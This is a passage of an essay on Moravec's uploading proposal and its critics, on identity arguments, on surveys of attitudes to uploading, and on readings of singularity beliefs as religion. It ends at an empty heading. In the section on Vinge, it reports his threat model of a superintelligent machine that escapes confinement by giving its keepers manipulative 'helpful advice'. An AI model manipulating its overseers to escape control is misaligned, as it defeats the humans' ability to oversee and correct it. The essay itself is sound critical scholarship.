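The forecasts from the 1970s failed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that nobody had funded an Apollo programme for AI, and that AI researchers' computers had stayed at about a million operations a second until 1990. The 1988 forecast did much better. His own figures implied that the supercomputer would take almost twenty-seven years, since the fastest machine of the day had a ten-thousandth of the power he wanted. But by 2004 Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about six million dollars, and measured their speed at over 10 trillion operations a second.

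Moravec had predicted that a smaller machine with the same power, 10 trillion instructions a second, would cost $10,000 by about 2020 or 2030. Grace (2015) found hardware prices fairly close to his later projections. At the paper's estimated price of about $3 for a billion floating-point operations a second, that much power would have cost roughly $13,000 in 2015, so it arrived on time or early.

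Robots developed more slowly than Moravec had hoped. He had wanted affordable general-purpose robots, able to climb stairs and handle objects, by about 2000. In 2004 he reported self-navigating vehicles with about the brainpower of "a guppy". He also chose the wrong method. He thought artificial neural networks were best at simple learning of the kind slugs do, and expected faster progress from robots that had to see and move in the real world. Neural networks have since produced the most capable AI systems. His choice makes it harder to treat him as the model of a man who forgot the body, because he thought giving a machine a body was the quickest way to make it intelligent.

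Uploading requires both fast computers and a way to read the program out of a living brain. Easton (1997), in *Moravec's Mind Age*, interpreted Moravec's 1988 book as placing mind transfer about fifty years away, around 2038. Researchers are still far from being able to do this with a human brain.

### Machine descendants

Moravec argued in 1978 that machines would start to displace people as soon as they were equally clever. "Regardless of how benevolent these machines are made," he wrote, "homo sapiens will simply be outclassed." The machines would cost less to make and maintain, and they could work in space, where keeping humans alive is expensive. They could also engineer their own successors, as Good had suggested. Communities with more machines and fewer people would grow faster, until people were a "parasitic drag" and their share of the population approached zero.

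Moravec didn't mind machines replacing humans, because individual people die anyway and a descendant of human culture, though not of human genes, would inherit the universe. He thought holding the machines back was much more dangerous, since civilization would sooner or later have to cope with a deadly virus or an asteroid. He saw uploading as an extra for "the egomaniacs among us" who wanted to be there in person.

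This forecast doesn't depend on uploading, since the machines would outcompete people whether or not anyone could join them. Hayles explained Weizenbaum's fear of computers as the panic of someone who thinks that being human means being in control. That explanation is hard to apply to Moravec's forecast, because he expected people to lose control and looked forward to what would follow.

Moravec's optimism rests on a guess that the machines would preserve everything people consider important, because doing so would probably benefit the machines. He didn't show that it would benefit them, or that they would think it did. Wiener had warned that people must put the right purpose into a machine they can't interrupt, and those who make the technical argument doubt that anyone knows how. If they are right, Moravec was too optimistic about the machines he expected.

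### The operation

In the 1978 version, the surgeon replaces clumps of about 100 neurons. In the later version, which Hayles read, it works through the brain in layers:

1. The patient lies awake, with an anaesthetic for the skull only. A robot surgeon opens the skull and lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. They map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and pick up the signals passing among the neurons.
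2. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer and runs it on a computer beside the table, giving it the same inputs as the tissue. A screen shows any differences between their outputs, and the surgeon adjusts the program until they almost disappear.
3. The patient gets a button. While he presses it, electrodes replace the layer's signals to the rest of the brain with those of the program. He presses and releases it several times, and should notice no difference.
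4. Once he is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the layer and sucks out the cells.
5. The hand sinks a little deeper, and the surgeon repeats the procedure until the skull is empty.
6. The surgeon lifts out its hand, and the body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of darkness, the patient opens his eyes in a new robot body "of the style, color, and material of your choice".

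Hayles calls Moravec's proposal a roboticist's dream that struck her as a nightmare. In her summary, the surgeon performs "a kind of cranial liposuction", turning the brain to purée while recording its information, and the patient wakes inside "the metallic body of the computer". Hayles leaves out the screen, the button and the new robot body, which makes the proposal sound sillier than it is. The button is there to convince the patient that he is losing nothing, and the new body shows that he doesn't plan to live without one.

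Hayles's complaint that Moravec merely made the old liberal self immortal fits his example of a patient who chooses his next body by colour. But Moravec also said that uploaded people would exchange memories and skills until each remembered mostly what had happened to others. In 1978 he predicted "a gradual erosion of individuality" and a community mind, which would have little in common with the self-owning individual Macpherson described.

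### Pattern and body

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) distinguished two views of what makes someone the same person over time. The first, which he called body identity, is that a person is the stuff of his body and survives only if that stuff continues. Moravec preferred the second, pattern identity, which defines a person as "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body". The person survives if that process continues, and "the rest is mere jelly." *Everybody has No Body*, a blog post about Hayles, quotes the same definition from page 117 of *Mind Children*.

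Moravec made it too easy to reject the view that a person is a body, because he took the body to be a particular collection of atoms. Few people would accept that version, since the body keeps replacing its matter, as Wiener had already pointed out. A more plausible version is that a person is a living animal, which stays the same animal as its atoms are replaced. Moravec's patient does not survive on that view, because the animal dies during the operation.

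He was also careless about which pattern he meant. In the same essay, he suggested an alternative for people who dislike surgery. A computer worn like glasses would watch its owner for years and learn to imitate him well enough to fool his friends on the telephone. When he died, it would take over his life in a mechanical body. But the computer could imitate what he did without reproducing the process that went on in his head, so by Moravec's own definition the owner might be dead.

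Hayles replies that people who treat information as separate from its medium have divided a single whole in their imagination. Moravec had admitted to something like this in the title of his essay. He held that mind results entirely from interacting matter, but that the possibility of copying it gives it "an independence and an identity apart from its machinery". So he and Hayles agree that he was separating mind from its medium, but not on whether this was a mistake. Her point that information always needs a medium can't settle the disagreement, because at every stage his patient's mind is running in brain tissue, in a computer or partly in each.

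Moravec even agreed that a human mind needs at least the appearance of a body. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) noted that people begin to hallucinate after twelve hours in a sensory deprivation tank, so he expected uploaded minds to need simulated bodies. In these bodies, they would move among true artificial intelligences like someone in a diving suit among dolphins. Weiss's review of Hayles, *Posthuman Pleasures*, describes a "truly bodiless mind" as the ideal at the end of Moravec's process. Moravec did think in the 1992 essay that such a mind might be wonderful, but he said it "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

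Moravec's phrase "in my head and body" raises a more serious difficulty. The surgeon copies the brain and throws away the rest, so if the process that makes someone a person runs through both brain and body, the copy is incomplete. The philosopher Andy Clark, quoted by TechCentral, calls the biological mind first of all "an organ for controlling the biological body". When a man is frightened, his heart races and his adrenal glands release hormones into his blood, and these changes affect how he feels and thinks. A perfect copy of his brain in a body without a heart or glands would receive different signals from the start, and might soon think differently.

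In 1992 Moravec estimated that a brain could be stored in under 10¹⁵ bits, and that a body and its immediate surroundings might take a thousand times as much. By these estimates, the surgeon may be leaving most of the information behind. Moravec regarded the simulated body as life support to keep the mind sane, so an approximate one would do. A critic who thinks the body is part of the person would want much more detail. Neither can settle how much detail is enough by reasoning about information in general, because the answer depends on what bodies contribute to thought.

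### Replacing the brain a little at a time

The operation is persuasive because there is no obvious moment at which the patient disappears. The philosopher David Chalmers later gave this thought a more careful form, notably in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose that engineers replace 1 per cent of a woman's brain each month with parts that do the same job. The argument runs as follows:

1. She is the same person after each month's replacement as she was before it.
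2. If she survives each of the hundred replacements, she survives all of them.
3. So the person with the wholly artificial brain is the woman who began.

Chalmers concludes that her consciousness would most likely remain, because he finds both ways of losing it along the way hard to believe. If it vanished all at once, one small part would have made the whole difference. If it faded, she would at some point call a sunset a brilliant red while experiencing hardly any colour, even though her reasoning was sound.

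One reply is that nobody could detect a loss of experience. Moravec's button illustrates the problem. If the program sends the right signals, the rest of the brain will react as usual and the patient will say he notices no difference, whether or not he has lost any experience. His report is evidence that the program works, which the surgeon already knew from the screen. Chalmers relies instead on how strange it would be for a rational person to be so wrong about her own experience. But someone who believes that experience depends on living tissue already accepts that the right signals can occur without experience, and may accept that such a mistake is possible too. The argument makes that belief seem less plausible but doesn't refute it.

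The argument also leaves out part of the operation that Moravec needed it to cover. The patient can test the replacement for each layer of his brain, but he can't test his new body before the old one dies. In 1978 Moravec said that moving to a new body was no different from fitting artificial limbs, kidneys and hearts. But a person with an artificial kidney still has the rest of her body, and her doctors can check that the two work together. To make the whole transfer gradual, the surgeon would also have to replace the body piece by piece, with parts that did everything the originals did for the brain.

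### Two successors

Moravec said that the uploaded program could be copied into several machines. The patient might then have two successors, A and B, each remembering his childhood and each believing he is the patient. They can't both be right in the ordinary sense. If both were the same person as the patient, they would be the same person as each other, but B could die while A lived on. Mind Matters (2025) raises this objection with three identical Smiths, and asks why anyone would bother with uploading if it only made copies.

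In 1986 Moravec considered whether two copies of a person are the same person. He imagined a machine that scans a traveller, takes him apart and sends his pattern to two receivers, which extends Wiener's idea of sending a person by telegraph. Moravec compared a person to a message. The sentence "I am not jelly" is one message however many books contain it, and he argued that two exact copies of a traveller are one person until their experiences make them different. In his view, destroying one copy the instant it arrives loses nothing, because everything the traveller might have thought or done is still possible, but destroying it after a year is murder. He admitted that there was no sharp line between the two cases.

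This is a reasonable way to count what the world loses, but it is less comforting to the copy who is about to be destroyed. Unlike a sentence printed in several books, a traveller who steps out of the receiver in Rome and sees a man with a gun has every reason to care which copy is destroyed. It won't help him to hear that someone in Paris remembers his mother. Moravec called such fear an "evolutionary hangover" from the time when each person had only one copy. But the traveller may believe everything Moravec says about patterns and still expect to see nothing more once the man fires.

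Replacing the brain gradually does not avoid the problem. In Moravec's operation, each layer keeps receiving and reacting to signals after the program has replaced it, until the surgeon cuts it out. If the surgeon instead left every layer in place and removed the electrodes, the program could run in its new robot body while the old brain controlled the old body again. There would then be two people who remembered pressing the button, and the one still on the table would have a strong claim to be the patient.

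## From 1985: Feminist and race critiques of uploading as escape from the body

Moravec's title, *Mind Children*, refers to descendants who would have no mothers, and the patient in his uploading scenario exchanges his body for one in a colour he likes. Since the 1980s, feminist critics have argued that such proposals express a masculine wish to escape bodies, birth and dependence on others. Scholars of race have added that only some people could think of the body as optional, because others had been treated for centuries as nothing but bodies.

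The thesis combines several claims:

- Men who promote uploading dislike having a body, and resent having been born and needing care.
- A mind that seems to have no body relies on physical work that other people do.
- Engineers who leave the body out of intelligence mistake one group's way of thinking for everyone's.
- The "human" whom uploaders want to improve on never included everybody.

Interviews and surveys could support or undermine the claim about motives, but the other claims could be true even if every advocate of uploading liked having a body.

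### Haraway, Stone, Balsamo and Adam

Donna Haraway, a historian of science trained as a biologist, published "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" in 1985, three years before *Mind Children*. She was writing for socialists and feminists, some of whom saw technology as a tool of male power and hoped to return to a more natural life. Haraway concluded that she "would rather be a cyborg than a goddess." She thought there was no natural life to return to, because medicine, industry and biology had already mixed people with machines and other animals.

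Haraway was equally opposed to escaping from the body. She warned that the cyborg might turn out to be "an ultimate self untied at last from all dependency, a man in space". Her examples of real cyborgs included women from South-East Asian villages who worked for electronics firms, and whose work joined them to machines without freeing them from anything. Her cyborg is therefore neither an argument for uploading nor a proof that uploading is impossible. She was concerned with who gains power from connections between people and machines, and who does the work.

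Allucquère Rosanne Stone raised the same concern about virtual reality in "Will the Real Body Please Stand Up?" (1991). She called forgetting about the body "an old Cartesian trick" and said that it silences the people whose labour makes the forgetting possible, usually women and minorities. A programmer who spends all night in a simulated world can forget his body more easily if someone else cooks his dinner. She also wrote that no virtual body, however beautiful, would slow the death of a person with AIDS. That is true of virtual reality, where the user still has a physical body, but Moravec's patient would no longer have the infected one. Her point about labour does apply to him, since somebody would have to build, power and repair his computer, though Moravec expected robots to do this work.

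Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, apply Haraway and Hayles to today's conversational AI systems. They count data centres, energy grids, training data and chat windows as an AI system's body. They do not claim that these systems are conscious. Because nobody can verify consciousness in a machine, they want regulators to consider the relationships people form with these systems. They also cite the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, who called in 2025 for a communal ethics that deals with digital, environmental and social systems together. But if a data centre counts as a body, an uploaded mind would have one too, so critics who accept this usage can't object that uploading is disembodied.

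In *Technologies of the Gendered Body* (1996), Anne Balsamo examined the promise that technology will loosen the constraints of gender. She studied bodybuilding, cosmetic surgery, reproductive medicine and virtual reality, and found that people could in principle use all of them to change what it means to have a male or female body, but mostly used them to reinforce familiar ideas. Cosmetic surgeons, for example, could reshape a face in many ways but tended to work towards a white Western ideal. In Cadigan's *Synners*, she noticed that the men enter the network to escape their bodies, as Visual Mark does, while the women use it to communicate. Her reading of one novel is weaker evidence about gender than her study of surgery on real patients.

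In *Artificial Knowing* (1998), Alison Adam examined the treatment of knowledge in AI systems that engineers had actually built. The makers of Cyc were trying to write down common sense as a huge collection of statements from which a computer could reason. Adam argued that this common sense belonged largely to educated professionals like the makers, who presented it as what everybody knows. She also questioned Soar, a program that its designers offered as a general theory of intelligence, because the psychological research behind it had relied on a small number of young, educated men solving puzzles. Both projects, she argued, neglected bodily skill. Someone may know how to calm a baby without being able to put that knowledge into statements.

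Her criticism is strong against systems like Cyc, which contain only what their makers write down. It applies less directly to uploading, because Moravec's surgeon copies neurons rather than written statements. A successful copy of a nurse's brain would preserve whatever part of her skill is stored there, though the copy might be unable to use that skill without suitable hands.

### Gender in the imitation game

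Turing's 1950 paper starts with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to decide which is which. The man tries to mislead the judge, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks what will happen when a machine takes the man's part.

In her prologue, Hayles asks why gender appears in Turing's test. She distinguishes the "enacted body", which is sitting in the other room, from the "represented body", which the judge infers from the words on the screen. The judge may match the two wrongly. Hayles concludes that technology now helps produce the connection between a person's body and the identity she presents. She thinks that by including gender, Turing called into question more about the liberal subject than whether it alone can think.

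Turing's biographer, Andrew Hodges, had called the gender game "a red herring". He argued that a man who imitated a woman successfully would prove nothing, because gender depends on facts that are not in the messages. Hayles replies that Turing presents the two games as parallel and never says he means them as a contrast. She thinks Hodges wants to protect the idea that thinking machines need not change what it means to be human. But she agrees with him that the body belongs in the discussion. In her view, having a body affects what kind of thinking a creature does, but doesn't settle who is a man or who can think.

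On a simpler reading of the gender game, the man sets the standard for the machine. Turing asked whether the judge would go wrong as often with the machine as with the man. If men fool the judge in 30 games out of 100, a machine that also succeeds about 30 times has done as well as they have. The philosopher Susan Sterrett argued in 2000 that this is a better test than the familiar one, because the man and the machine both have to imitate something they are not. Her reading gives the gender game a purpose without requiring any conclusion about what gender is. Turing's text doesn't settle the matter, because later in the paper he gives the other player's part to a man without explaining the change.

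Stone describes a real case that resembles Turing's game. In the 1980s, a middle-aged male psychiatrist posed as Julie, a disabled older woman who said she typed with a stick attached to her head, on a computer conference in New York. Someone online had once taken him for a woman, and he had been struck by how openly women talked to each other. Julie became a trusted friend to many women on the conference, one of whom went to find her and discovered who he was. The case supports Hayles's claim that the represented body can differ from the enacted one. But Julie's friends cared which body had been typing, and some felt betrayed.

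### Plant and Rothblatt

Sadie Plant rejected the assumption that computing belongs to men. In *Zeros and Ones* (1997), she traced its history through Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's planned computer in 1843, and through weaving, since Babbage took the idea of punched cards from looms. Plant thought men had treated both women and machines as equipment, and she expected both to escape men's control as networks spread. She wasn't defending uploading, though. Elsewhere, she read the hacker in *Neuromancer* as being invaded by the network rather than conquering it, and she thought men who hoped to leave the flesh behind had misunderstood what the network would do to them. Adam found Plant too optimistic and wanted more attention to politics.

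Martine Rothblatt does defend uploading. She is a transgender woman, a lawyer, and an entrepreneur who helped found the satellite radio industry and later started a drug company. In *The Apartheid of Sex* (1995), she argued that the law should stop dividing people into two sexes according to their genitals. In a later edition, *From Transgender to Transhuman* (2011), she extended the argument, reasoning that if flesh shouldn't determine a person's gender, it shouldn't determine who counts as a person either. In *Virtually Human* (2014), she proposed making "mindclones" from people's messages, videos and other records. Her proposal resembles Moravec's idea of a computer worn like glasses and has the same weakness, since a good imitation need not be the person.

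Her motive, however, is hard to reconcile with the thesis. She objects to what other people impose on someone because of her body, and a person can object to that without wanting to be rid of bodies. One advocate can't refute a generalisation about many, but Rothblatt's case shows that uploading can appeal to someone for feminist reasons. A critic might answer that people of any gender can adopt a masculine ideal without noticing. If so, no advocate's account of her own motives could count against the thesis. Kubie's interpretations of his colleagues had the same problem. Balsamo's research suggests a better objection, that people who could choose any body might still choose conventional ones.

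### Race and the definition of the human

Companies promised an escape from race as well. A 1997 television commercial for the telephone company MCI said there was no age, gender or race on the internet. In *Afrofuturism*, a 2002 issue of the journal Social Text, Nelson calls the belief that technology would eliminate such distinctions "perhaps the founding fiction of the digital age". She quotes Timothy Leary, who campaigned for LSD in the 1960s and later promoted computers. He predicted that the human form would become a matter of "individual whim, style, and seasonal choice", and Moravec offered his patient much the same choice. Nelson asks who could cast off an identity so easily.

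Nelson also criticises Stone's 1995 book about the multiple selves people adopt online. Long before the internet, W. E. B. Du Bois had written about the "double consciousness" of black Americans, who had to see themselves through white people's eyes as well as their own. Nelson accepts that Stone knew a divided self could be a response to oppression, but thinks Stone was too quick to celebrate it as a source of pleasure.

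In the same issue, Alexander Weheliye makes a related criticism of Hayles. Her picture of the human comes from Macpherson, who defined it by freedom from the wills of others. This picture excluded enslaved people, who were legally subject to an owner's will. Because Hayles starts from it, Weheliye argues, her posthuman often looks like "little more than the white liberal subject in techno-informational disguise". He notes that her examples include the Six Million Dollar Man and Robocop, and suggests she could at least have added the Bionic Woman. Hayles also borrows the word "rememory" from *Beloved*, Toni Morrison's novel about slavery and its aftermath, but doesn't discuss what the novel implies about who counted as human.

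Hayles was attacking the liberal subject, as Weheliye acknowledges. *N. Katherine Hayles and Humanist Technological Posthumanism* quotes her remark that this subject's claim to be universal "depends on erasing markers of bodily difference, including sex, race, and ethnicity". She saw the problem but didn't look for people whose history began with something other than the liberal subject. Weheliye is right that a historian who writes that "we" became posthuman should explain who "we" were.

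Weheliye finds his alternative in recorded music. The phonograph separated voices from bodies decades before the Macy conferences, and early listeners described the recorded voice as ghostly. From the 1920s, record companies sold the voices of black singers to a public that thought of black people as more bodily than anyone else. He also discusses the vocoder, which makes a voice sound robotic. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed it to transmit speech using less bandwidth, and R&B singers later combined its sound with traditional soulful singing. Listeners can hear both a person and a machine in such a song without supposing that the singer has left her body. If recording taught people to think of a voice apart from its speaker, they began to separate information from bodies well before Shannon defined it.

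"The Whiteness of AI" (2020), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, is about how AI is portrayed, not about uploading. Cave and Dihal looked at humanoid robots, virtual assistants, stock pictures and films, and found that most of the machines had white features or spoke like white people. They suggested that this is partly because many designers are white, and partly because white societies associate intelligence, professional work and power with white people. They also suggested that machine servants that look white let an audience imagine a life of leisure without any people of colour in it, even as servants.

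Anyone can check the pattern by searching for pictures of robots, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because all of them predict white robots. Cave and Dihal also suggest that when white audiences imagine machines taking over, they imagine superior beings who resemble themselves. This may explain how robots look in films about machine takeovers, but the owner of Wiener's bottle factory would have the same trouble stopping the factory whether or not its control system had a face.

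### What surveys can test

In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, psychologists Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) ran four studies of public attitudes to uploading, with 952 participants. Each participant read a version of Moravec's operation in which a scientist puts tiny machines into his own body to replace his neurons one by one and copy them to a computer. Participants then rated his action from 1 to 7.

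The table shows how much more men approved than women, in points on that scale. The middle column of figures adjusts for age, and the last also adjusts for interest in science fiction. In the pilot and Study 1, the last column also adjusts for religiosity, education, and income or social status.

| Study | Participants | Difference | With science fiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot | 268 Americans, online | 0.16 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |
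| Study 1 | 160 visitors to a Finnish library | 0.47 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Study 2 | 221 visitors to the same library | 0.61 | 0.29 (not significant) |
| Study 3 | 303 Finnish students, online | Not reported | Not reported |

The University of Helsinki's press release, *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), also reports that men approve of uploading more, but attributes the difference to the American sample, in which the researchers found none. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that Finnish men and women with the same exposure to science fiction are equally accepting. Study 2 does not support so strong a conclusion, because its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from women approving 0.05 points more to men approving 0.64 points more.

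It is also debatable whether to adjust for interest in science fiction at all. The adjustment is sensible if men just come across the idea of uploading more often through science fiction. But if science fiction attracts men because it appeals to a masculine wish to escape the body, that interest is part of what the thesis describes, and comparing only men and women who are equally interested would hide some of the effect.

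The same studies are a better test of whether people favour uploading because bodies disgust them. In Studies 2 and 3, participants more prone to sexual disgust were more likely to condemn the scientist. In Study 2, disgust at dirt and disease made no significant difference. For the general public, the evidence suggests the opposite of the thesis, though a small group of enthusiasts could still have the motive critics ascribe to them. One speculation in the press release is that sexual disgust matters because digital copies could multiply by division, as an amoeba does, making sexual reproduction obsolete. If that is right, some participants disliked uploading because it does away with birth.

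Study 1 varied whether the scientist's mind entered a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. The destination made no significant difference to participants' approval. If they had objected mainly to the loss of living flesh, they should have objected less to the chimpanzee. But with only about 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Fear of death may explain more of the support for uploading than dislike of the body does. In Study 2, people who were more anxious about death approved of uploading more. *Women Want the Heavens, Men Want the Earth* reports four studies of 5,000 undergraduates. PsyPost's *Why do men support life extension technologies more than women* (2020) identifies them as students at the University of Arizona. In all four studies, men favoured indefinite life extension more than women did, and women were more likely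 to believe in an afterlife. Religiosity and attitudes to science explained only part of the difference. Life extension keeps the body alive, so support for it can't come from a wish to be rid of the body.

Attitudes to uploading also vary with beliefs about the afterlife. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality* (2023) reports on 1,007 people, 46 per cent of them men, who read a similar story. Average approval of uploading was 4.58 out of 7 among those who believed in no afterlife, 4.21 among the uncertain and 3.91 among believers. If women believe in an afterlife more often than men do, this could produce a sex difference in attitudes to uploading that has nothing to do with bodies, but the results include no comparison of men and women that would test this. The data came from the same project as *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021), which found that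 people with more Machiavellian personalities, meaning those more willing to manipulate others, viewed uploading more favourably.

*Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, which describes a survey built around a website about two fictional uploaded characters, finds that people have become more favourable to uploading over the last few years, though no more aware of it. More of them would now upload if their bodies were dying. Someone who would upload only in that case isn't trying to escape from a healthy body.

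Most of these questions have people judge a stranger's decision, which doesn't show whether they would want to do the same. A more direct test would be to interview men and women who have arranged to have their brains preserved, and ask whether they would rather wake in a computer or in a healthy young biological body. Those who chose the biological body would mainly be trying to avoid death. If many chose the computer, and more of them were men, the critics would have some of the evidence they need.

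## From 1993: The singularity and superintelligence read as religion, projection and ideology

If fear of death draws some people to uploading, an obvious comparison is with religion, since Jews and Christians have long hoped that the dead would rise in new bodies. Scholars have made that comparison since the 1990s, using popular books about AI and the singularity. Other critics explain such books, and warnings about superintelligence, by the habits of corporations or the history of eugenics. The hope of living forever in a computer and the fear that a machine will kill everyone may have different causes and different believers, so it matters which belief each critic is explaining.

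### What Vinge and Kurzweil predicted

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. An acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years already. Vinge therefore committed himself to dates, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come about in four ways:

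- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up".
- People and computers work so closely together that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge quoted Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, but thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. A machine that far surpassed people would no more be their tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He doubted that anyone could keep it locked up. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it would have nearly two years to consider each minute of conversation, and could eventually give them "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He also distrusted built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competitors would build machines without them.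 He concluded that the human race might become extinct.

He had hoped that technology that makes people cleverer would be a safer path, but one of his readers pointed out that it might create "a rather sinister elite". Even immortality troubled him, because after a few thousand years a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop, and one that kept growing might feel little kinship with the person it had been.

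Vinge also wrote that if he was wrong, people would see computer hardware performance begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex machines. Processor clock speeds did level off at about that time, but engineers kept increasing computing power by running many processors at once.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more optimistic. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that a computer would pass for a human being in conversation by 2029. He dated the singularity to 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He reasoned that each generation of technology helps engineers build the next, so computing power keeps doubling. Thirty doublings multiply a quantity by about a billion, so the forecast depends heavily on how long the doubling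 lasts. Kurzweil expected people to merge with the machines and thought uploading would be possible by about the end of the 2030s. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept the 2029 and 2045 dates and predicted that tiny robots would connect people's brains to remote computers during the 2030s.

Kurzweil promises his readers a place in the singularity, whereas Vinge warns them that they may not survive it. An explanation of Kurzweil's appeal may therefore not apply to Vinge.

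### Salvation by machine

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Western technology had developed alongside Christianity and had never replaced it. He began in the Middle Ages, when some monks and scholars came to see the practical arts as a way to recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost. He traced this idea through Francis Bacon to nuclear weapons, space travel, genetic engineering and AI, relying mostly on what inventors and scientists wrote about their own work. In the chapter on AI, he criticized the hope of freeing an immortal mind from its body by uploading it, not the fear of superintelligence.

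Noble's case is strong for Bacon, who said that science could help repair the effects of the Fall. It is weaker for AI researchers who weren't religious, since Noble has to suppose that they absorbed the idea from the culture around them. People have also wanted to escape death without Christian influence. Two centuries before Christ, the first emperor of China sent expeditions to look for an elixir of immortality.

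Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a narrower comparison that is easier to check. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch and the Book of Revelation. Their writers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected God to give people purified bodies so that they could live there. Geraci found the same elements in popular science books on robotics and AI. Moravec, Kurzweil and others were frustrated by the limits of the body and looked forward to a virtual world that people would share with intelligent machines. People there would have left their bodies, gained greater mental powers and become immortal because they could be copied without limit.

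For his 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci interviewed roboticists and AI researchers, including some at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec worked. He also did fieldwork in Second Life, an online world where people live through characters they design, and met users who hoped to move there for good. This fieldwork is better evidence than books alone because it shows that some people do hope for such a life, though it doesn't show how many. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci called the belief in transcendent computers and uploading "ubiquitous" in public discussions of robotics and AI, but people often discuss ideas they don't believe.

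Like Noble, Geraci was explaining a hope. Kurzweil fits Geraci's pattern well, but Moravec fits it less well because he regarded uploading as an extra for egomaniacs and was content for machines to inherit the universe without him. Vinge hardly fits it, since his new world might have no people in it.

In a later book on AI in India and the United States, extracted in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci traces technology's promise of salvation to Christian theology and says apocalyptic thinking permeated medieval Europe. Comparing countries would help to test whether Christianity is responsible. If he is right, then at least before they read the same books, researchers raised among Hindus should be less drawn to such promises than their American colleagues.

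Ruby Thelot recently extended this kind of reading from the hope to the fear. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds six stages in stories about the end of the world, and matches each to a belief about AI:

| Stage | In the AI version |
| --- | --- |
| A soiled world | Human bodies and minds are flawed |
| Prophecy | AI will free people from their mortal bodies |
| Tribulation | People lose their jobs and society is upended |
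| Existential risk | A superintelligence that doesn't share human values may end humanity |
| Divine intervention | A researcher works out how to give it the right values |
| Utopia | People live in abundance, or as minds in a digital world |

Few people believe everything in the right-hand column. Kurzweil's readers may hope to leave their bodies, while those who expect extinction don't think a utopia will follow it. Thelot says that paradise requires the cataclysm in both the Christian and the AI stories. But people who want to halt AI research are trying to prevent the cataclysm, and think any paradise would depend on avoiding it.

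The scheme also fits a very wide range of warnings. One of Thelot's own examples of an intervention is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last moment. An astronomer who reported a real asteroid and asked for money to deflect it would supply the prophecy, the risk and the intervention. Thelot concludes that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". The resemblance alone can't establish where the anxieties came from, because the scheme would also fit a warning based on telescope observations.

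### Hayles on transhumanism and superintelligence

Hayles says little about superintelligence. In her Metanexus essay, she compares transhumanism to "an obsessive and very neurotic lover" whom she keeps trying to leave. Superhuman machines come up in Vinge's definition of the singularity and Moravec's claim that people will embrace intelligent machines as their children, both of which she discusses as rhetoric. She doesn't consider whether anyone could build such machines, what they would do, or how people might stop them.

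She does notice a contradiction when transhumanists say the singularity will be a complete break with everything people have known, yet assume that "we" will be there to enjoy it. She also doubts that parental love, which evolved over millennia of biological reproduction, would transfer to machines made differently. Vinge had the first worry himself, and the second is a good objection to Moravec.

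Her evidence comes from science fiction. In Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, people respond to their artificial successors by enslaving them. Hayles expects the androids to replace humanity in Dick's world because people have ruined their own environment, and she doesn't suggest that the androids would need to attack anyone. In Nancy Kress's "Beggars in Spain", a millionaire has one of his twin daughters altered so that she never needs to sleep. She outstrips her sister, and other people come to resent the "Sleepless". A Sleepless friend asks her whether she would give money to one beggar in Spain, then a hundred, then a thousand. He wants to persuade her that the gifted owe nothing to people who can't repay them, but she eventually decides that people should help each other anyway. Hayles uses the story against transhumanists who treat society as a set of contracts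 between individuals.

Near the end of *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles considers the possibility that machines will cause people either to die out or to become machines themselves. She answers that the posthuman marks the end of one conception of the human, not the end of humanity. This is a reasonable reply to someone who mourns the liberal subject, but not to someone who expects machines to kill people. Her criticism of transhumanism is therefore mainly about the hope of escaping human limits, including by uploading. She comes closest to explaining a fear of machines in her reading of Weizenbaum, who feared ordinary computers.

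The philosopher Russell Blackford replied to the essay for the IEET. He shares much of Hayles's scepticism about uploading but says she never made the case against it. He also objects that she promises to show that all versions of transhumanism share questionable capitalist assumptions, but shows this for only some. Many transhumanists, especially in Europe, seem to be socialists or social democrats. Blackford was "simply astounded" by her claim that transhumanists neglect social justice. He had often seen them discuss it, though he had also met some who seemed heartless about it. He warns her against relying too much on novelists, who need danger and suspense and so have reason to make any new technology go wrong.

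### Chiang's corporations

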